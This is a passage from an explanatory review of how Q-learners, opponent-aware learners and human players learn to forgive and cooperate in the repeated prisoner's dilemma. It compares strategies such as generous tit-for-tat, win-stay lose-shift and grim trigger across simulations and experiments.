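GTFT forgives defection with a probability between 0 and 1, but a Q-learner does not store such a probability. Apart from exploration, it either always forgives in a given situation or never does. More exploration is a poor substitute because it affects every situation equally. A TFT player that explores two thirds of the time forgives one third of defections, but it also cooperates only two thirds of the time after its partner cooperates. Its responsiveness, the difference between these two rates, is then 1/3, which in this game is too low to reward cooperation even if the game never ends.

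A Q-learner would also have no reason to copy a GTFT partner. Against any reactive partner, cooperating costs c and returns br one round later, so the two values differ by

δbr − c

in all four situations. If the partner forgives one third of defections, the difference is 0.8, and the learner becomes an unconditional cooperator. At the limit on forgiveness, where the difference is zero, it has no reason to prefer any particular probability.

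### Which strategies can last

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, checked all 16 memory-one strategies without random responses. For each one, they assumed that both players used it, calculated the eight values, and tested whether the strategy's own move had the higher value in every situation. Three strategies passed this test for a range of discount factors: ALLD, win-stay lose-shift, and grim trigger. A grim trigger player cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round, so one defection ends cooperation for good unless both later cooperate by chance at the same time.

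Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, give the conditions for the donation game when exploration is rare.

| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only partner defected | Only player defected | Both defected | Lasts if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLD** | D | D | D | D | Always |
| **Grim trigger** | C | D | D | D | δ > c/b |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | C | D | D | C | δ > c/(b − c) |
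| **TFT** | C | D | C | D | Only in a tie, at δ = c/b |
| **ALLC** | C | C | C | C | Never |

TFT fails because a TFT player does better to forgive another TFT player. Suppose that only the partner defected in the last round, again with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. If the player retaliates, the two take turns defecting, and the player's payoffs are 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on, worth about 11 in total. Cooperating from now on earns 2 in every round, worth 20. But if both players always forgive, each does better to defect. GTFT forgives only some of the time, so a learner that must choose between always and never forgiving cannot settle on it.

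This test is stricter than the equilibrium test that TFT passed earlier. Two TFT players who start by cooperating never see a defection, so their bad response to one never lowers their payoffs. A Q-learner, however, has values for all four situations, and exploration ensures that it encounters each of them.

Exploration also makes grim trigger a poor way to cooperate. If each player makes the lower-valued move one time in a hundred, two grim trigger players stop cooperating after about 50 rounds on average and need about 10,000 more to start again, so both cooperate in only about 0.5 percent of rounds. Win-stay, lose-shift players usually resume cooperation after one round of mutual defection. In effect, they never forgive a partner who defected while they cooperated, but always forgive when both defected.

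Too much exploration also undermines win-stay, lose-shift, because random defections make future cooperation less valuable. Geng and colleagues derive a formula for the discount factor δ that the strategy requires. With b = 3 and c = 1, δ must exceed 0.53 if players explore 2 percent of the time and 0.89 if they explore 20 percent of the time. If they explore more than about 23 percent of the time, no discount factor is high enough.

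A learner can also miss the best reply because it encounters a situation too rarely. Usui and Ueda let a Q-learner play against a fixed grim trigger player with payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0. At δ = 0.2, the best reply is to defect, but the learner adopted grim trigger. Its first defection ended cooperation permanently, so it could update the value of exploiting a cooperative partner only once. When the partner made a mistake one time in a hundred, cooperation occasionally restarted and the learner correctly learned to defect.

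### From defection to win-stay, lose-shift

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that players who start at ALLD can leave it if their starting values are optimistic enough, even though ALLD always passes the test. Both players in their model use the same table of values, which is known as self-play.

For example, suppose b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9 and η = 0.2, and the players do not explore. After mutual defection, they value cooperating at 5 and defecting at 6. After mutual cooperation, they value cooperating at 12 and defecting at 13. Defecting also has the higher value in the other two situations, so both players begin as defectors.

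| Round | Both players | Value that changes |
|---|---|---|
| **1 to 10** | Defect | Defecting after mutual defection falls from 6 to 4.9, below the 5 for cooperating |
| **11** | Cooperate | Cooperating after mutual defection rises from 5 to 6.7 |
| **12** | Defect | Defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 13 to 11.6, below the 12 for cooperating |
| **13** | Cooperate | Cooperating after mutual defection rises to 8.0 |
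| **14 onwards** | Cooperate | Cooperating after mutual cooperation rises from 12 towards 20 |

In rounds 11 and 12, the players use a strategy called lose-shift, which cooperates only after mutual defection. They pass through it on the way from ALLD to win-stay, lose-shift, and it is not one of the three lasting strategies.

The proof requires optimistic starting values for cooperating after both mutual defection and mutual cooperation. After mutual defection, the value must be above 0, which is what endless defection earns in the donation game. Otherwise defecting never looks worse than cooperating, and the players never try cooperating. After mutual cooperation, the value must be above δ(b − c)/(1 − δ²), here 9.5, which is what players would earn by continuing to alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If it were only 8, they would alternate forever. The proof also sets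 upper limits on these starting values, 9.5 for the first and 20 for the second.

To get suitable values in practice, Bertrand and colleagues suggest letting the learner play at random for a while. A random partner cooperates half of the time, so both moves get high values. They used a similar method for learners with a neural network instead of the table, and these learners also went from ALLD to win-stay, lose-shift.

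With a little exploration and a low learning rate, players still reach either lose-shift or win-stay, lose-shift with high probability. In simulations with an exploration parameter of 0.2, they never learned to cooperate.

The proof relies heavily on both players sharing one table. When the estimated value of cooperating after mutual defection rises above that of defecting, both players switch in the same round, and each immediately earns b − c. A player learning separately who switched first would earn −c and might well conclude that defecting is better. Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis.

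### How random fluctuations help

In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) gave each player its own table. Their learners use a close relative of Q-learning that uses the average value of the moves the player would make in the new situation, including exploratory ones, instead of the best value.

They first removed chance from learning by calculating each update from exact averages. Players who started with random values reached win-stay, lose-shift at most 40 to 50 percent of the time, even with favourable learning and exploration rates. In another simulation, players learned from the actual results of batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, so chance affected every update. These players reached win-stay, lose-shift more than 80 percent of the time.

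During these runs, the shares of ALLD and grim trigger first grew and then shrank, while win-stay, lose-shift kept spreading. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that chance fluctuations push players out of ALLD and grim trigger more easily than out of win-stay, lose-shift. They present this as a hypothesis because they had no mathematical theory of the fluctuations.

Geng and colleagues later showed that random fluctuations in the values shrink with the square root of the batch size. In the stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation is stable even without repetition, players stopped defecting sooner when batches were smaller. In the repeated donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, their learners also moved from ALLD to win-stay, lose-shift. But these learners began by choosing moves at random, which may have given them the optimistic values that Bertrand and colleagues describe, so the experiment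 doesn't separate the effect of luck from that of early optimism.

Learning this way is slow. Barfuss and Meylahn's players needed about 100,000 rounds to reach high levels of cooperation when they learned in batches, and about a million when they updated after every round. They think an influential earlier study found little cooperation partly because its simulations were too short. The results may also depend on how players explore. Under softmax, another common rule that Barfuss and Meylahn did not test, the probability of a move changes smoothly with its value, so players could forgive sometimes.

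Noise also helped the gradient learners in Wolfe and Plotkin's population, but it led them towards GTFT because they could choose any level of forgiveness. Win-stay, lose-shift did well in evolving populations for a different reason: it resisted unconditional cooperators.

### Learners that can choose probabilities

Like introspective players, ordinary gradient learners ignore the later benefit of responsiveness, which is that the partner learns to cooperate. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a rule that takes this benefit into account. The learner predicts its partner's next gradient step and adjusts its own strategy to make that step more favourable. Its own step has two parts:

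- the usual gradient, with the partner's strategy held fixed
- the effect of its strategy on the partner's next step, multiplied by how much that step changes the learner's own payoff

For example, if a learner raises its responsiveness above c/b, its partner starts learning to cooperate. Only the second part of the step includes this effect.

Foerster and colleagues tested pairs of memory-one players in a game equivalent to the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, using a discount factor of 0.96. In 50 runs with exact gradients, play was consistent with TFT 81 percent of the time for opponent-aware learners and 21 percent for ordinary gradient learners. On a scale where mutual defection earns 0 and mutual cooperation earns 1, opponent-aware learners averaged 0.94 and ordinary learners 0.02. With an average that low, a fifth of ordinary learners cannot have been cooperating, so the TFT count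 is only a rough measure of reciprocity.

We also can't tell from this how much these players forgave. In this game a reciprocator can forgive up to 48 percent of defections, but the more it forgives, the less reason its partner has to learn to cooperate. That may explain why play stayed close to TFT.

Whether opponent-aware learners cooperate also depends on how large a learning step they expect their partner to take. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), they nearly always defected when they expected steps much smaller than their partner's actual steps, and almost always cooperated when they expected steps about three times as large as the actual ones. The game was a prisoner's dilemma between transparent opponents, but the results resembled those for the repeated game.

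Geng and colleagues found a clearer path to GTFT by letting players learn which of 100 reactive strategies to use, instead of which move to make. Four of the strategies were near the corners of the square, and the other 96 were random. Each player gradually used a strategy more often if it earned more than average against the current population. With b = 5 and c = 1, players first favoured ALLD, then TFT, and then a GTFT strategy at (0.99, 0.24).

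This is the same sequence as in Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulation because the equation for these learners has the form of the replicator equation. Here, a strategy's share means how often players choose it instead of how many players have it.

After favouring GTFT, players cycled among GTFT, ALLC and the reverse of TFT, which cooperates after a defection and defects after cooperation. Cooperation nevertheless stayed close to 100 percent. The payoffs suggest how the cycle starts. Among GTFT players, ALLC earns 3.92 per round and GTFT 3.84, so ALLC spreads. Once ALLC is common, both ALLD and reverse TFT can exploit it and earn more than 4.9. But while GTFT dominates, ALLD earns only about 1.2 and reverse TFT 2.4, so ALLD becomes much rarer, leaving reverse TFT better placed to exploit ALLC.

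## What people do in repeated games

In games with errors, people forgive, but mostly not in the way GTFT does. They tend to overlook a partner's first defection and retaliate if the partner defects again, whereas a GTFT player treats every defection alike. It is less clear how people adjust their strategies. The experiments provide evidence against several learning rules but do not establish that people use any particular one.

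### GTFT-like and Pavlov-like students

Wedekind and Milinski (1996) looked for GTFT and win-stay, lose-shift (Pavlov) in human play in *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*. The players were 58 first-year biology students in Bern who played for money and did not know the theory, according to a textbook chapter, Frozen Evolution's *In the real world, where the players sometimes make mistakes*. In the simultaneous game, both players chose at once, as in the models described so far. In the alternating game, they took turns being the one who could help. Computer simulations had favoured Pavlov in the simultaneous game and GTFT in the alternating one.

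In both the simultaneous and the alternating game, about 30 percent of the students played like GTFT and 70 percent like Pavlov. The Pavlov-like players seemed to do better in the simultaneous game, and the GTFT-like players earned more in the alternating game. But the students kept to their type of strategy even when the other type earned more. The Pavlov-like players also lost less to defectors than the theory predicts.

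The two groups differed in what they did after they had defected and their partner had cooperated. One group almost always cooperated on the next move, and the other, about twice as large, almost always defected. But TFT and ALLC players also cooperate in this situation, so we can infer little from the 30 percent about how often these students forgave a defection.

Grim trigger players also defect in this situation, but unlike Pavlov players they keep defecting after mutual defection. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber point out that the students rarely cooperated after mutual defection, and conclude that many of them were probably playing some form of grim trigger. *Frozen Evolution* describes the same data differently, saying that both groups almost always followed their strategy in the remaining situations. If Fudenberg and colleagues are right, the experiment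 is poor evidence for Pavlov.

### Games with deliberate errors

Fudenberg and colleagues ran an experiment with 384 people at Harvard. In the main treatments, a computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players learned when their own moves were reversed, but saw only the move their partner made, not the one intended. Each game continued with probability 7/8 after every round, and players met about eleven partners in a session.

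In a survey afterwards, many participants wrote that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt after one defection. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore measured two kinds of behaviour:

- **Leniency** is waiting before punishing. They counted how often a player kept cooperating right after the first defection in a game that had been fully cooperative until then.
- **Forgiveness** is returning to cooperation after punishing. They counted how often a player who had cooperated, met a defection and then defected went back to cooperating.

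The rest of the literature on GTFT uses a single number, q, for both. The table shows the results for the last four games of each session. For comparison, the last column gives the largest q that defectors cannot exploit, calculated as 1 − c/(δb(1 − 2ε)), where ε is the error rate.

| b/c | Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness | Estimated share of forgiving strategies | Limit on q for GTFT |
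|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 1/8 | 32% | 29% | 15% | 31% | None |
| **2** | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% | 29% | 0.24 |
| **2.5** | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% | 44% | 0.39 |
| **4** | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% | 57% | 0.62 |
| **4** | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% | 78% | 0.67 |
| **4** | 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% | 53% | 0.71 |

(For b/c = 1.5, the paper gives a leniency of 29 percent in a table but 17 percent in the text.)

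Leniency more than doubled between b/c = 1.5, where universal defection is the only equilibrium, and b/c = 2, where cooperation can also be an equilibrium. Forgiveness rose only at the next step, from 2 to 2.5. The forgiving category is broad and includes plain TFT and ALLC. At b/c = 1.5, TFT alone accounts for 19 of the category's 31 percentage points.

Errors made people more lenient and more forgiving, but both measures were higher when one move in sixteen went wrong than when one in eight did. Fudenberg and colleagues call this surprising, though the difference in forgiveness could be due to chance. GTFT's limit also falls as errors become more common, but only from 0.67 to 0.62, so it can hardly explain the drop in leniency.

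The entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's atlas of replications lists one replication of the study, a successful one by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

### Why this is not GTFT

A GTFT player lets a first defection pass with probability q, which is its leniency. After punishing, it cooperates again with probability q if the partner defected again and with certainty if the partner did not. Its rate of returning to cooperation, or forgiveness, should therefore be at least as high as its leniency. In the experiment, forgiveness was never much more than half of leniency. A mixture of very generous and very strict GTFT players could produce this pattern, because the strict players punish more often and so account for most of the cases where forgiveness is measured. But other evidence also suggests that people were not playing GTFT.

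Players responded to what their partner had done two rounds earlier, which a GTFT player ignores. When Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which of 20 strategies people used, the most common cooperative ones at b/c ratios of 2 and above waited for two or three defections before retaliating. Some of these, such as Tit-for-Two-Tats, return to cooperation afterwards, while lenient versions of grim trigger never do. At an error rate of 1/8, the estimated share of players using win-stay, lose-shift was zero, although it is an equilibrium when b/c is 4.

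The 20 strategies did not include GTFT, and simulations showed that the method would misclassify a GTFT player as one who waits for three defections before retaliating. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with strategies that involve chance. They concluded that most of the leniency came from longer memory rather than random forgiveness, but they describe this as a first step.

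Longer memory also explains how people could be so lenient without making defection the best strategy. At an error rate of 1/8 and b/c ratios of 2 and above, they forgave first defections more often than GTFT's limit allows. If they had forgiven every defection this often, defectors would have done best. But someone who overlooks one defection and punishes the second still deters steady defection. At b/c = 4, against the estimated mixture of strategies, ALLD would earn 21.0 points per game, TFT 29.0 and Tit-for-Two-Tats 29.7.

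A subtler way to exploit this leniency was to defect in the first round and then play Tit-for-Two-Tats. At b/c = 4, a player who did this would have earned slightly more than anyone else. According to the estimates, no one did this, perhaps because the gain was only 0.2 percent.

### A partner who gives one coin more

In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar studied how people respond to a partner's generosity. Participants thought they were playing with another person, but the partner was a computer program. In each of 53 rounds, both could give away up to ten coins, each worth twice as much to the receiver as to the giver. One version of the program returned exactly as many coins as it had received in the previous round, like TFT. The other returned one more coin than it had received.

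In the treatments with errors, the computer removed two coins from a gift in eight of the 53 rounds. The receiver did not know whether a small gift was intended. The table shows the average number of coins that the 184 participants in the analysis meant to give.

| Program | No errors | Errors in both players' gifts | Errors in participant's gifts | Errors in program's gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
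| **Returns the same number** | 7.6 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| **Returns one more** | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.3 |

Errors made participants give much less to the strict program but hardly changed how much they gave to the generous one. Without errors, the difference between the programs was not statistically significant. Participants also judged the strict program less kind and more selfish when errors occurred, but their opinion of the generous program changed little.

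One extra coin is enough to make up the loss from an error if the participant simply matches the last gift. Under strict reciprocity, a loss of two coins passes back and forth between the players indefinitely. The generous program adds a coin every second round, so the loss disappears after four rounds, before the next error comes after six.

This kind of generosity has an advantage over GTFT's. A GTFT player who forgives more becomes less responsive, but a partner who always adds one coin still returns an extra coin for every extra coin received, up to the maximum of ten. Participants therefore had as much reason to give to the generous program as to the strict one. The experiment shows that generosity can be beneficial when mistakes happen, but it does not measure how generous people themselves are.

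### Strategies people choose when moves are certain

Most experiments don't introduce errors deliberately, and in these people typically use simpler and less lenient strategies. Dal Bo and Frechette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked participants to state their strategies and found that ALLD, TFT and grim trigger made up the majority. Heller and Tubul (2023), in *Strategies in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, grouped players by their observed behaviour. They found five clusters, close to ALLD, grim trigger, TFT, ALLC and a version of TFT that starts by defecting. Players in these clusters deviated moderately but systematically from the pure strategies.

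These results are compatible with those of Fudenberg and colleagues, who used their own list of strategies to reanalyse two earlier experiments without errors. Across those experiments and their own treatment without errors, lenient strategies had a share of 13 percent, compared with 57 percent in games with errors. A player has less reason to excuse a defection if every defection is deliberate.

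Participants who can choose only between cooperating and defecting in each situation cannot play GTFT. Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, removed this restriction by letting 124 participants set their probability of cooperating, in steps of one percentage point, for the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes. The participants played 60 games with a continuation probability of 0.95.

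Most of the strategies involved chance. About 30 percent of participants chose exactly TFT, grim trigger or ALLD, and another 25 percent came close to one of them. Mixed Tit-for-Tat was the most common type with random responses. The table compares it with GTFT and semi-grim, a strategy that another group of economists considers typical of human play.

| Chance of cooperating after | Mutual cooperation | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Mutual defection |
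|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GTFT** | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| **Mixed Tit-for-Tat** | About 1 | Intermediate | Intermediate, but higher | About 0 |
| **Semi-grim** | About 1 | Intermediate | The same | About 0 |

Like GTFT players, players of mixed Tit-for-Tat sometimes forgive a partner who defected while they cooperated, but they do not forgive after both have defected. If two of them happen to defect in the same round, they may therefore never cooperate again, whereas two GTFT players soon would.

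With experience, participants moved away from random responses and towards TFT, grim trigger and ALLD. When Romero and Rosokha let participants use rules based on more than the previous round, some replaced random responses with fixed responses to longer histories. Some people may therefore forgive at random as a substitute for waiting to see whether a defection is repeated.

Recent data show a similar pattern. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran new sessions with 240 people at continuation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95. Participants sustained cooperation with strategies from the TFT and grim trigger families and rarely used win-stay, lose-shift. These results describe types of strategy and don't include an estimate of q.

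### Different strategies, same moves

Unless people state their strategies, researchers have to infer them from moves, and many strategies produce the same moves as long as nobody defects. Fudenberg and colleagues note that errors help because they reveal how players respond to defection. ALLC's estimated share was 24 percent in their games without errors and at most 6 percent in those with errors. Some of the apparent unconditional cooperators in the games without errors may have met too few defections to show how they would respond.

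Even games with errors provide little data for telling strategies apart. The estimates use four games of about eight rounds each. In these 32 rounds, a partner who always meant to cooperate would have defected by mistake about four times. If these defections are separate, a GTFT player with q = 2/3 has a 20 percent chance of forgiving all four, which would make the player indistinguishable from someone who plays Tit-for-Two-Tats.

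The result also depends on which strategies researchers consider. Romero and Rosokha cite two analyses of the same treatment from an earlier experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that 55 percent of players used TFT, while Yves Breitmoser estimated that 90 percent used semi-grim. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2018), in *God does not play dice, but do we?*, later reanalysed 145,000 decisions and, according to Romero and Rosokha, again found strong support for semi-grim.

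Romero and Rosokha could check these estimation methods because they knew which strategies their participants had chosen. When they allowed only pure strategies, which have no random responses, the estimates counted random versions of TFT, grim trigger and ALLD as the pure versions. When they used Breitmoser's list, the estimates put semi-grim among the most popular strategies, although nobody had chosen it. These results cast doubt on both the semi-grim estimates and estimates that find only pure strategies. An average forgiveness rate is also ambiguous, because a rate of one third could mean that everyone forgives a third of the time or that a third of players always forgive and the rest never do.

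### How people adjust their strategies

Two studies have tested particular learning rules against human behaviour. McAvoy and colleagues tested selfish learning, in which players keep any change that raises their own payoff. They used data from the experiment in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*. Students in Kiel and Hamburg played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told what kind of opponent they had.

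Some students played against a generous program and others played against an extortionate one, which earns more than its opponent if the opponent cooperates. Against either program, a student earned the most by cooperating in every round, so a selfish learner should come to cooperate with either one.

| | First three rounds | Last three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation with the strongly generous program** | About 31% | 85% |
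| **Cooperation with the strongly extortionate program** | About 31% | 33% |

Students learned to cooperate only when doing so did not leave them earning less than their opponent. The difference disappeared when participants knew from the start that they were playing against a computer. McAvoy and colleagues conclude that concern for fairness affects how people learn. This is good evidence against purely selfish learning, but it does not confirm the team learning they propose, because any strong dislike of unequal payoffs could have the same effect.

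Fairness may matter less for forgiveness. After the games with errors, Fudenberg and colleagues had participants divide money with a stranger. Those who gave more were not more lenient, and giving was not consistently linked to forgiveness. The researchers therefore attribute leniency and forgiveness to strategic reasoning.

In *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) compared a wider range of learning rules. They started from experiments in which people on a network chose one move for all their neighbours. On average, people who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. Those who had just defected cooperated at roughly the same rate whatever their neighbours did. Cimini and Sánchez call this pattern moody conditional cooperation.

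In simulations, players started out behaving this way, and a learning rule then adjusted their probabilities. When players copied successful neighbours, cooperation depended on the shape of the network, and each run usually ended with a single surviving strategy, which varied between runs. When players chose best responses to their neighbours' last moves, everyone defected. Neither outcome matches the experiments, in which the network made no difference to cooperation.

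Only reinforcement learning did better. Under this rule, players repeat moves that earn at least the payoff they aspire to and avoid moves that earn less, without looking at others' payoffs. If they aspired to a payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, about 30 percent cooperated on every network, and the probabilities settled near those in the experiments. But Cimini and Sánchez built the moody pattern into the strategies from the start, so their model explains the pattern's strength and persistence better than its origin. Players on these networks must also treat all their neighbours the same way, so the experiments don't show whether people would forgive an individual partner.

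Q-learning, one form of reinforcement learning, does not fit human play well. In Kasberger and colleagues' standard version, learners cooperated less than people in all twelve games. With a continuation probability of 0.75 and a moderate reward for cooperation, people cooperated about 60 percent of the time and Q-learners less than 1 percent. The learners often used win-stay, lose-shift, and they hardly ever used grim trigger when they kept the same partner throughout. When they explored much more, they cooperated slightly more than people in the two games most favourable to cooperation.

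### Short sessions and limited memory

These comparisons cover very different lengths of time. Participants in the games with errors each played about 90 rounds, while Barfuss and Meylahn's learners needed about 100,000 to reach high levels of cooperation. Kasberger and colleagues stopped training only when neither learner had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. As they point out, people have been learning to cooperate all their lives. An experiment therefore mostly records habits people bring to it, plus a little adjustment.

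That adjustment was still incomplete when the sessions ended. Fudenberg and colleagues found that players opened with cooperation 72 percent of the time if their previous partner had done so, and 65 percent otherwise. But at b/c = 4, where defectors did badly, 16 percent of participants defected in more than 85 percent of rounds. They cooperated so rarely that they had little chance to discover its benefits.

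No experiment appears to have varied how many past payoffs people can compare and then measured their forgiveness, so the prediction that a short payoff memory limits generosity remains untested. *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) comes closest, but it varied how many past moves people could see. In that study, 368 students played 150 rounds in groups of eight, with randomly changing, anonymous partners. Before each choice, a screen showed between zero and four earlier rounds with that partner. The payoffs were those of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, plus one point per round.

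Cooperation fell to about 10 percent when students saw no history. It was highest, at about 60 percent, when they saw two rounds, and significantly lower when they saw four. Students who saw only defection were more likely to return to cooperation if their history covered one round than if it covered two to four.

The students were in different situations, so this result doesn't show that a short memory makes people more forgiving. One round of defection could be a lapse, while four in a row suggest a player who will keep defecting. A test of payoff memory would have to show every participant the same moves and vary only the record of what different strategies had earned. If participants also set their own probabilities, as in Romero and Rosokha's experiment, researchers could observe q directly instead of inferring it from a few defections.
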